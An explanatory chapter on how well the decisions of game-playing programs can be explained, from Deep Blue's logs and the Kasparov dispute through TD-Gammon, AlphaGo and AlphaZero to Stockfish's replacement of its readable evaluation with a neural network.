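These limits mattered during the match, when Kasparov wanted to know why the machine had played as it did. In game 1, Deep Blue was already losing when it moved a rook to d1 on move 44, which lost at once. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt at first dismissed the idea that a bug could have made the machine choose a random move. Another participant said Hyatt had suggested that the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see. Hyatt changed his mind when someone quoted the relevant passages of Hsu's book. Hsu wrote that the same bug had cost a smaller version of the machine a pawn in a training match, that it had to do with the control of thinking time, and that a colleague fixed it that night.

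The bug is well documented, but its effect on Kasparov is not. Boyd, in a University of Houston broadcast, repeats the writer Nate Silver's argument that the strange move shook Kasparov's confidence because he took it for a sign of superior intelligence. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says the idea that the bug won the match is speculation, and Hyatt had never seen Kasparov say anything of the kind. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), an eyewitness report by two computer scientists, describes an exuberant Kasparov taking questions from the audience after the game.

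Game 2 did trouble Kasparov. Most people expected Deep Blue, playing White, to move its queen to b6 on move 36, threatening to win material. Instead it exchanged pawns on b5, and on move 37 it moved its bishop to e4. The Independent's *Chess* column called this "a very human sort of decision" because the machine had turned down quick gains to keep Black's pieces shut in. Kasparov could not understand how a computer could find the bishop move and then, at the end of the same game, miss what he called an easy draw. He had missed the draw too, and had resigned. After game 3 he suggested that people might have been choosing some of Deep Blue's moves.

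Schaeffer and Plaat explained both the brilliant bishop move and the mistake by how far ahead Deep Blue could search. The consequences of the bishop move were within that distance, and the draw was slightly beyond it. This explanation doesn't require going through any of the billions of positions. A general understanding of the method can be more useful than a complete record of one search.

The machine's log for move 37, which Hyatt reproduces, supports this account. After searching to the tenth level, the program still ranked the queen move first, at 55 points, or about half a pawn. At the eleventh level, the queen move's score fell to 32, and the program switched to the bishop move, which scored 37. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, made the same switch within seconds on later hardware. Crafty has a different evaluation function, so its switch is good evidence that no grandmaster had to intervene.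 This evidence doesn't explain the choice on move 36, which Hyatt's extract does not cover.

Even with the log available, the experts disagreed about why Deep Blue chose the bishop move. Hyatt considered the choice purely tactical, because the queen move did not really win a pawn. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Deep Blue had seen the material it could win and had correctly judged that Kasparov would get too much in return. The extract contains only scores and expected moves, so it cannot show which of the 8,000 patterns decided the choice. Schaeffer and Plaat put the thinking time at roughly 15 minutes, but the extract's last entry has a time of 199, presumably in seconds, which would be a little over three minutes.

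Kasparov did not have this evidence during the match. According to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a newspaper report, he asked for printouts of the logs, especially for game 2. IBM agreed to leave a copy with a neutral party but would not release the logs yet. Its team leader, Chung-Jen Tan, said the computer had received no human help during the games. The logs later became public, and analysts who studied them found that Deep Blue had made several serious mistakes. Kasparov later praised the machine's play in game 2 for its "very human sense of danger".

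Publishing the logs at once might not have settled the argument. The search was not exactly repeatable, so a rerun that produced a different move would not have proved cheating. The dispute also shows that the explanation gap can be much wider for outsiders than for developers. The team knew about the bug in game 1 by the next morning, while Kasparov had only the moves to go on.

### How much the designers' knowledge explained

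The knowledge did make Deep Blue stronger. In early tests, a hardware fault slowed a single chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial chess program on a personal computer. The slowed chip still won all ten games it played against two of the leading commercial programs. Ten games are few, and the chip differed from those programs in its search as well as its evaluation, but raw speed cannot account for the result. This makes Deep Blue a less clear example of the Bitter Lesson than Sutton suggests. His claim about the long run still stands, however. By 2005 Hsu thought something less complicated might be able to beat Kasparov, because programs with less knowledge were giving top players trouble simply by searching deeply enough.

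The hand-written knowledge also explained some decisions very well. In game 6 Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn, which left it about two points behind in material. As Hsu remembered it, the evaluation function valued the danger to Kasparov's king at three points, so Deep Blue's overall score was about one point in its favour and it kept attacking. A chess player can understand this reason and dispute the three-point value. Other programs of the time undervalued king safety in that position, won a pawn back, and lost the attack and then the game.

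So the claim that designer knowledge made earlier systems explainable is true of Deep Blue's patterns and its score for any single position, but much less true of its choice between two moves, which could depend on billions of those scores. Adding knowledge also did not always make the system easier to understand. The team went from about 6,400 features in 1996 to more than 8,000 in 1997, and the machine played better, but Campbell and colleagues wrote that there were now so many features that their relative values were hard to tune. Niblett had run into a similar problem with far fewer rules.

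The argument that the explanation gap must widen needs a starting point, and in 1997 the full reasons for a Deep Blue move were already far too long for anyone to follow. Developers who replace a hand-written evaluation with a neural network, as Stockfish's later did, also give up scores that people can read.

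## From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero: learning a game by self-play

In late 1991, while colleagues at IBM were still working towards Deep Blue, Gerald Tesauro was testing TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had learned largely through self-play. It generated its own games and learned from their results. Its evaluation function was a neural network, and nobody set the weights by hand.

In backgammon, two players move checkers in opposite directions along a track according to rolls of the dice. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it all the way back. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so a search has to consider several hundred continuations for each player's turn. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that this ruled out the deep searches that worked in chess. A backgammon program had to judge positions well without looking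 far ahead. TD-Gammon learned to do this without the recorded expert games that Tesauro had used to train his earlier program, Neurogammon.

### Learning from the next prediction

The result of a game arrives only after dozens of moves, and it doesn't reveal which of them were good. Temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in the name, compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the end. If the network gives White a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a 60 per cent chance one half-move later, the earlier prediction was probably too low. The training procedure then changes each weight by

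α × (next prediction − current prediction) × (g₀ + λg₁ + λ²g₂ + …)

Here g₀ is how much the current prediction would rise if the weight rose slightly, g₁ is the same quantity for the previous position, and so on. The number α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

Suppose, for example, that α is 0.1, λ is 0.5, g₀ is 2, g₁ is 1 and there are no earlier positions. The prediction has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, so the weight changes by 0.1 × 0.10 × (2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.025. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next prediction. If White wins, which counts as 1, and the last prediction was 0.9, the difference is again 0.1. TD-Gammon made four predictions, for a normal win and a double-value win by each side, and applied the formula to each.

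The network began with random weights and chose the moves for both sides, so its first games could last for thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's lone checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed, and build "points", where two or more checkers together block the opponent.

### What Tesauro put in and what he found inside

In the first experiments, the network received only the number of checkers at each location. One version had 40 hidden units, the units between the inputs and the outputs. After training on 200,000 games, it was about as good as Neurogammon, which played at a strong intermediate level.

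In the early 1990s, designer knowledge still made a self-taught program stronger, and the versions of TD-Gammon that became famous used it. From version 1.0 onwards, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made inputs, which encoded concepts that experts considered important. Version 2.0 also searched two half-moves ahead, and a formula from the 1970s decided when to double the stakes. With this help, TD-Gammon came close to the best human players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against experts, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

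Tesauro also examined the weights of the version without hand-made inputs. The weights leading to the hidden units formed orderly spatial patterns of positive and negative values, roughly like the features a human designer might have chosen. This is an early example of interpretability research on a game-playing network, but the evidence is weak because recognising a pattern by eye doesn't establish that it affected the choice of move.

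He learned more from the order in which the network learned concepts. The first ones, such as "blots are bad", fit into a simple weighted sum like Shannon's. Later it learned that the value of some features depends on the rest of the position. Holding the 7 point, for example, is useful while a player still has other checkers to bring home, but becomes a liability once all the others are home.

Tesauro also explained how TD-Gammon could choose good moves even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while masters have to distinguish between moves that are much closer than that. The positions a player can reach with one roll are very similar, so the network misjudged them all by about the same amount and still ranked them correctly. Its estimate for a single position was therefore less reliable than its ranking of moves.

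### The opening that disappeared

For about thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This is called slotting, and it risks a hit for the chance to build a strong point quickly. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two checkers furthest from home higher. In 1992 Robertie published an article with the program's rollout analysis, in which it played out each option thousands of times with different dice and compared the average results. A few top players tried splitting in tournaments and did well. By 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play.

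A rollout gives evidence that one move is better than another, but no explanation. Players sometimes worked out a lesson for themselves. In a position from the 1988 World Cup, TD-Gammon recommended holding a different point in the opponent's half of the board than experts would have chosen, and a rollout scored its move nearly a tenth of a point higher. Experts concluded that the 17 point was a better place for an advanced defensive position than most of them had realised. Roycroft had used his endgame table in much the same way.

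People could also describe TD-Gammon's weaknesses. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games. He found its judgement in vague positions far better than his own, but its technique poor in some positions that a person could calculate. Tesauro thought that searching one half-move further would remove many of these errors.

He was less sure why self-play had worked, and wrote that a complete understanding was still far away. The dice probably helped because they forced the program into a wide variety of positions. Without dice, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work when it played itself. The Go program KataGo later gave researchers good reason to worry about this.

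### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

Go has no dice, and it has far more possible moves than chess. Players take turns to place stones on a 19 × 19 grid, where they try to surround territory and capture enemy stones. There are about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one in three stages, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*:

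1. A policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games. It was right 57 per cent of the time on positions that it had not seen.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and learned to win more often. It beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games.
3. A value network, which predicts the winner from a given position, learned from 30 million positions generated by self-play. Each came from a separate game, because an earlier attempt with whole human games had led the network to memorise their results.

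The developers also supplied some Go knowledge. Most of the inputs followed directly from the rules, but two indicated whether a move would win or escape a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo also judged positions by playing quick games to the end with a simpler policy, which was built partly from hand-made patterns. Still, the policy network predicted 55.7 per cent of expert moves when it received only the board and the recent moves. Most of what the network learned about human play came from the experts' games rather than from the developers.

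AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead selectively instead of examining every line to a fixed depth. It runs thousands of simulations from the position on the board. Each one follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, gets a value for it, and updates the averages for every move on the path. At each step of the path, the search picks the move with the highest total of

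Q + k × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits, and k sets its size.

Suppose there are only two moves, k is 1, and the policy network gives move A 99 per cent and move B 1 per cent. Move A has an average value of 0.10. After 100 visits to A and none to B, A's total is 0.10 + 0.99 × 10 / 101, or about 0.20, and B's is 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, so the search stays with A. With more visits to A, A's bonus shrinks and B's grows. After 260 visits, B's total is slightly higher than A's, at about 0.16, and the search tries B once. If the position after B turns out to be worth 0.30, B's total rises to 0.38 and the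 search keeps returning to B.

When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The policy network determines which moves the search examines first, but a move to which it gives a very low probability can still be chosen if its search results are good enough.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

The next version did without human games, hand-made Go features and quick games to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the predicted result v. It trained in a loop:

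1. Start with random weights.
2. In each position of a self-play game, run 1,600 simulations and record π, the share of visits that each move received.
3. Pick moves in proportion to these shares for the first 30 moves, then always play the most visited move.
4. When the game ends, record the result z for every position in it, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
5. Adjust the weights so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z.
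6. Play 400 games between the new network and the best one so far. If the new one wins more than 55 per cent, use it to generate the next 25,000 self-play games.

The adjustment in step 5 reduces a quantity called the loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. If the search gave 80 per cent of its visits to one move and 20 per cent to another, a network that gave each move 50 per cent has a penalty of 0.69. The penalty falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network matches the search. The last term, in which θ stands for all the weights and c is a small constant, penalises large weights, which helps stop the network from fitting chance patterns in its training games.

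The loop works because the search usually picks better moves than the network would on its own. The network learns to imitate the search, and a better network makes the next search stronger. A developer can explain every symbol in the loss, but none of them refers to territory, ladders or anything else about Go. Like the entries in Thompson's table, the answers the network learns from come without reasons.

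After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning and search methods but had started from human games and kept the hand-made features, so its loss is fairly direct evidence that human knowledge had stopped helping.

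Knowledge about training still helped a great deal. In the team's tests, two changes to the network's design, neither specific to Go, each improved AlphaGo by about 600 Elo points. Search mattered even more. The larger network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search and 5,185 with the full search, so a complete account of the network would leave much of the program's strength unexplained.

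Removing human knowledge made AlphaGo Zero stronger, but probably not much less explainable. AlphaGo's networks had learned from human games and received some hand-made inputs, yet nobody could read them either. Readability had already been lost when a learned network replaced a list of named features. Designer knowledge therefore made earlier systems explainable only when it was in a form that people could inspect.

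### What the program rediscovered

AlphaGo Zero's games suggest that it learned much of what people already knew about Go. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It also found corner sequences that professionals commonly play, and later preferred new variations on some of them. In 49 per cent of positions from professional games, its network gave the highest probability to the move the professional had played. The figure was 51 per cent for the larger network and 54 per cent for a network trained on human games, although the network trained on human games lost to the self-taught player.

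This overlap matters for the explanation gap because if a self-taught program reaches many of the same ideas as people, researchers can look for those ideas inside it, as they later did with AlphaZero.

AlphaGo Zero did not always learn things in the order people do, though. Beginners learn about ladders very early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. DeepMind had avoided this difficulty in the first AlphaGo by telling the network, as part of its input, whether a ladder would work.

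### AlphaZero: one method for three games

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise that encouraged the search to try new moves. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

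| Program | Human games | Knowledge of the game that the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | None | Rules, expert features as inputs, a doubling formula |
| AlphaGo | About 30 million positions | Rules, ladder inputs, hand-made patterns for quick games |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Rules, the board's symmetries |
| AlphaZero | None | Rules, typical game length and number of legal moves |

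AlphaZero relied on the rules of the game in both its search and its network. The search used them to work out the position after each possible move and to recognise the end of the game. For chess, the network's inputs recorded castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress, and its outputs covered every way a piece can move. The designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and chose the search procedure. These choices depend more on knowledge of computing than on knowledge of chess, but the method would not work unchanged in a task where nobody can write down the rules.

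In tests at one second per move, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. During that time, 5,000 specialised chips generated the training games and 64 more trained the network. DeepMind then held a 100-game match between the two programs at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000. Stockfish had 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched, while AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips. Silver and colleagues said they had chosen the settings to match computer chess tournaments. Critics objected that a fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from saving time for difficult decisions, that one gigabyte was too little for so many threads, and that such different hardware made a fair comparison hard.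 These objections make the margin of victory uncertain, but a program without any written chess strategy had still reached the level of the strongest engines.

AlphaZero searches far fewer positions than Deep Blue did, but its evaluation of each one is much harder to read. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero examines 4.8 million in a minute. Reading them at one per second would take about eight weeks, compared with about 720 years for the positions in a three-minute Deep Blue search. Deep Blue scored each position using named patterns with 8,150 adjustable values, while AlphaZero used a network whose main layers contain more than 22 million weights, if they had the sizes given for the smaller AlphaGo Zero network.

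The developers could still explain in general terms why the combination worked. A network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong, and minimax can carry the largest error back to the choice of move. AlphaZero's search averages many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel out. This explanation does not account for any particular move.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from two of AlphaGo's developers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that Go players learn to play this kind of move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake.

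Marc Lanctot was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office. Their commentator, Lucas Baker, knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, but he paused and then struggled to work out why the program had chosen the move. Many people in the room could not explain it. They spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be.

A speaker in a film about the match, whom Google Arts & Culture quotes, said that by AlphaGo's calculations there was a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose Move 37. This figure estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how good AlphaGo judged it to be. In AlphaGo's published design, the search took its probabilities from the policy network that had learned to predict human moves. The stronger self-play version of the network worked less well in the search, perhaps because people consider a wider range of promising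 moves. The low probability therefore explains why the move surprised people, but in the search it counted against the move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog post, points out that the move must have had a very high average value to overcome such a low probability.

AlphaZero's policy network learned to predict the choices of the program's own search. A high probability there would instead mean that the search was likely to choose the move, but it would still not explain why.

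The search's estimate of winning comes closer to explaining the move. AlphaGo preferred move 37 because simulations that passed through it kept producing good results, and the estimate is a correct, if short, answer to why it did not play something more conventional. But it doesn't show what about the position made the move good. A player who knows the number cannot use it in another position, and can dispute it only by continuing the game. Thompson's "It's in the table" had the same limitation, although his numbers were certain and AlphaGo's estimate could have been wrong.

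Silver and colleagues published more than these two figures for a move in an informal game against Fan Hui: the value network's estimates, the averages from the search, the results of the quick games, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations for each move, and the line of play that AlphaGo expected. The expected line was probably the most useful to a player. Fan Hui replied with a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted. A strong player can work out what a move is for by studying such a line, but AlphaGo does not explain the reason.

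To explain move 37 adequately, someone would have to identify a feature of the position, such as the stone's effect on the centre of the board, and say when a shoulder hit on the fifth line should work and when it should fail. People could then test the explanation on new positions before seeing AlphaGo's choice. The discussion in London came after the move and included no such test. Google DeepMind quotes Lee Sedol as saying the move convinced him that AlphaGo was creative, but his comment is about originality and doesn't explain why the move worked.

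According to Silver, Go players now consider the move reasonable and have added it to their knowledge of the game. They had to work out for themselves where the idea applies, as backgammon players did after TD-Gammon changed their openings.

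## Stockfish: replacing a readable evaluation with a neural network

AlphaZero and Stockfish differed in their search, training and hardware, so their match could not isolate the effect of a learned evaluation. Stockfish's history comes closer to a controlled comparison. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network to do the job of an evaluation function made of named, hand-written terms, but kept the alpha-beta search that used the evaluation's scores. Stockfish's open-source code history records what the developers changed, why, and how the new version did in test games.

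### One position, thirteen terms

For almost three years the program contained both evaluations, and a user could print them side by side. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces a developer's example. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight. White has five pawns, Black has six, and it is Black's move. The hand-written evaluation, which the developers call "classical", gave the following breakdown in pawns, with positive numbers for White:

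| Term | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Value of the pieces, by type and square | −0.73 |
| Imbalance | Useful combinations, such as a pair of bishops | −0.21 |
| Pawns | Weaknesses such as isolated or doubled pawns | +0.16 |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens (four terms) | How well each kind of piece stands | +0.06 |
| Mobility | Safe squares the pieces can move to | +0.83 |
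| King safety | Danger to each king | −0.27 |
| Threats | Attacks on weak points | −0.46 |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with no enemy pawn in a position to stop them | −0.79 |
| Space | Secure squares in the centre | +0.37 |
| Winnable | Correction for endings that are hard to win | 0.00 |

Stockfish kept a middlegame and an endgame value for each term and blended them according to how much material was left. The table gives the middlegame values, which determine nearly all of the score here because most of the pieces are still on the board. They add up to −1.03, and the final score was −1.00, which means Black is about a pawn ahead.

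A chess player can follow this evaluation and argue with it. Black has an extra pawn and two passed pawns, on b5 and h4, and together these outweigh White's greater mobility. A player who valued that mobility at two pawns instead of 0.83 would prefer White, and could point to the line of the table where they disagreed.

### Fishtest and the terms nobody had to explain

The table does not show why the mobility was worth 0.83. Many of Stockfish's values were chosen only because versions using them had won more games than versions using the alternatives.

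The developers test changes on Fishtest, a system that Gary Linscott started in 2013 and that runs on volunteers' computers. The blog Chess for All Ages (2015) quotes a talk that explains why they need it. Programmers usually write small tests with known correct answers. A chess programmer can use such tests to check that a move is legal, but not that it is good strategy, because the programmer doesn't know the correct move. The developers therefore test a new version by having it play against the old one.

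Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes how the project tests a proposed change. The versions with and without the change first play fast games, with ten seconds each plus a tenth of a second per move. If the change passes, they play again with six times as much time. The maintainers then review the code and can still reject it, particularly if it is complicated and gains little.

The number of games is not fixed in advance. Fishtest compares two hypotheses about the change, for example that it loses 3 Elo points and that it gains 1. As results come in, it calculates

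log (probability of these results if the change gains 1 / probability if it loses 3)

and stops when this reaches +2.94 or −2.94. Since e^2.94 is about 19, the results must be 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

These limits applied to a 2019 change that simplified a term for the defence of the area around the king. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20191123-2334* (2019) reports that the slower test took 152,107 games. The new version lost 85 more games than it won and still passed, because a simplification only has to avoid making the engine meaningfully weaker. One argument for the change was that it might help another change to the same code pass its own test.

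Developers still got ideas from chess. A 2018 change applied the king-safety term in more positions, and several contributors expected this to help with tactics. But Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181227-2038* (2018) also traces the change to recent tests that "seemed to hint" at a gain in Elo.

Fishtest can also tune the numbers. Suppose a bonus is set at 50. Fishtest runs two games between a version with 54 and a version with 46. If the version with 54 wins both, the bonus rises slightly, say to 50.4. Over thousands of games the bonus settles on a value, and Fishtest can tune many bonuses this way at once. Deep Blue's team had set most of their weights by hand.

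To guard against changes passing by luck, Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* recommends at most four or five attempts at one idea. It allows developers to combine two small adjustments that failed separately and retest them together, but a new concept has to pass alone. None of these rules requires developers to know why a change works. So even before Stockfish adopted a neural network, they knew what each term in the evaluation measured, but often not why its weight worked or whether the term helped for the reason its author had in mind.

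### What the network returns

The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters are in reverse order). Yu Nasu designed it in 2018 for shogi. Its inputs record which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few of them, so the program can update the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them from scratch. The network is small enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate a position in less than a microsecond.

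According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on scores from moderate-depth searches of millions of positions, whereas AlphaZero had learned from the results of its own games. The network therefore learned to estimate immediately what a search would find a few moves ahead. A participant in the GitHub discussion *About removal of classical evaluation* understood that the classical version of Stockfish had supplied these scores. If so, the first networks indirectly inherited some of the hand-written knowledge.

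In the position above, the network put White ahead by 1.54 pawns, while the readable evaluation favoured Black. The two scores differed by about two and a half pawns. The only explanation the user got was a split of the network's score into "material" (−0.57) and "positional" (+2.12). "Positional" covers everything except material, so it might refer to White's mobility, an attack on the black king or something without a name.

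The program also printed a value for each piece, which it calculated by removing the piece and evaluating the position again. White's queen was worth 12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04. Black's pawn on e5 had a value of 0.12 in White's favour, which means Black would be slightly better off without it. A player might reasonably guess that the pawn blocks Black's bishop on g7, but the output doesn't confirm this.

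The network also has eight alternative sets of later layers, and it uses one of them depending on the number of pieces on the board. The set for the fullest boards would have put Black 1.37 ahead in the same position. That set was not meant for positions with this number of pieces, so its output isn't evidence of who stands better. But a user who wanted to know why the two sets differed would again find only a material number and a positional number.

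### How much the change was worth

The developers merged the network into Stockfish on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more time and eight threads, the gain was 89. The program became stronger even though it examined only about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

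These figures probably isolate the network's effect best, because the developers had not yet adapted the rest of the program to it. Within weeks they had built a hybrid that, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, used the network when material was fairly even and the faster classical evaluation otherwise, and gained about 20 more Elo points. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out in September. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives the estimated gain over Stockfish 11, and that estimate includes the effect of this tuning.

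Later comparisons show a wider difference but are harder to interpret. *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, 2025) tested Stockfish 16 with each evaluation against other engines. Stockfish scored 3,779 with the network and 3,484 with the hand-written terms. Another programmer, Jörg Oster, replied that the developers had spent years improving the search for use with the network, and that those improvements might not suit the old evaluation. The same rating list supports his point. It includes an entry, labelled the final hand-written Stockfish, with a score of 3,470. If that is the last version before the network, nearly three years of work on the search had added only 14 points with the old terms. The evaluation and the search had become hard to separate, so the 295-point difference does not measure the evaluation alone.

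In July 2023 the developers deleted the classical evaluation, for reasons given in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. They had kept the code partly in the hope of finding new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but it had led to neither. It made up about a quarter of Stockfish, and the program used it only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its mistakes.

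Removing the readable evaluation made Stockfish slightly weaker, by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. A critic in the GitHub discussion objected that the change would have failed as an ordinary simplification, and this seems right. On the normalised scale that Fishtest uses for its limits, the losses were 3.7 to 4.6 points, whereas a simplification described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220927-0554* (2022) had a lower limit of a 1.75-point loss. Although the developers had adopted the network because it won games, they removed the readable evaluation to save themselves maintenance.

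Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation terms. According to its release notes, it also added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, replacing the old evaluation in its last remaining use.

### Looking for the old terms in the new network

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, used Stockfish's classical evaluation to study its neural network while both were still available. For each of 100,000 positions, they had Stockfish 14.1 calculate the thirteen classical terms and the scores from both evaluations.

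They first looked for the weighted sum of classical terms that came closest to the network's score, and report that it explained less than 50 per cent of the variation. They also estimated each term's Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over all the combinations in which it could appear. These values should add up to the total that the weighted sum explains. The values add up to 100 per cent for the classical evaluation but about 75 per cent for the network, which is inconsistent with a total below 50. The terms therefore left at least a quarter of the variation in the network's score unexplained, and possibly more than half.

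Some of the remainder may be knowledge that people already have. A weighted sum cannot represent a term whose importance depends on the rest of the position, but networks learn such dependences well, as Tesauro found in backgammon.

Material accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in the classical score and 41 per cent in the network's. The share for passed pawns was slightly higher in the network's score. The share for king safety fell from 8.6 per cent in the classical score to 1.9 per cent in the network's, although the classical calculation was elaborate and included weak squares, the pawn shelter and the attacking pieces.

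Pálsson and Björnsson selected positions in which the two evaluations gave opposite sides a clear advantage and examined them by hand. The classical evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately, while the network's assessments were more realistic. From this they inferred that the network had found a better way of judging king safety, not that it ignored the king. This is plausible, but nobody wrote down how the network did it, so a developer could not have added the method to the old code.

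The network also did better in positions with forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, even when the threat would take several moves to carry out. The classical version could find these threats only by searching. This fits the network's training, which used scores from searches.

Pálsson and Björnsson examined the network with linear probes, which are simple models trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain information about the concept. They probed the inputs and the first hidden layer, and every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer. Accuracy was more than four times as high for "winnable", the second most important term, but barely higher for "space", which hardly affected the score. The network therefore seems to have learned some of the concepts that its score depended on. But the researchers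 did not test whether changing the activations changed the score, and they did not probe the later layers because the information there was too compressed.

Other researchers have used terms from Stockfish's classical evaluation, in the version called Stockfish 8, as a vocabulary for reading AlphaZero's network.

### Named features return

The network that Pálsson and Björnsson studied is now several generations old. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added "threat inputs", which directly encode which pieces are under attack. According to the release notes, these inputs made evaluations more accurate. In Stockfish 19, released later that year, the developers removed redundant threat inputs, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and dropped the small second network, according to its release notes. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 over Stockfish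 18, but these figures cover all the changes between versions, not just the new inputs.

These inputs are a small exception to the pattern in which programs improve as designers supply less knowledge. The developers judged that attacks and pairs of pawns would be useful inputs, and the program got stronger. Still, whether one piece attacks another follows from the rules of chess, and training determined how much an attack matters. A reader can name more of the inputs than before but can't explain the score any better.

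Recent Stockfish networks are trained on hundreds of billions of positions with scores from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach. Much of what Stockfish's network contains is now a compressed copy of Leela's evaluation, so a full account of where that evaluation came from would have to explain Leela as well.

### Who lost the explanation

Players and teachers lost the most. They could explore the evaluation's terms in an interactive online guide, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 2017. A University of Vermont course page shows the evaluation as a dozen lines of code that a student can read. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), the developer of ShashChess, a program based on Stockfish, objected to the removal. Others answered that the old evaluation was a lot of code to maintain and that anyone could keep it in their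 own copy. Old versions are still available, but people can use them only to understand the judgements of a weaker program.

Stockfish's current evaluation command, documented in *UCI & Commands*, prints the value of each piece and the material and positional parts of the evaluation. Some chess knowledge is still visible in this output. In the documentation's example for the starting position, White's f-pawn is worth 1.49 and its h-pawn 0.61. A player would expect the f-pawn to be worth more because it helps protect the king.

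A Stockfish score of +1 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. The Stockfish FAQ explains that the network's scores depend much less on material, so the developers redefined +1 as a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The new number is probably clearer for someone who only wants to know who is winning.

The developers can no longer correct a single judgement by editing a line of code. They can change the network's inputs, training data or design, or adjust its scores outside the network. Stockfish 18, for example, corrects the network's scores using patterns it has found earlier in the same search.

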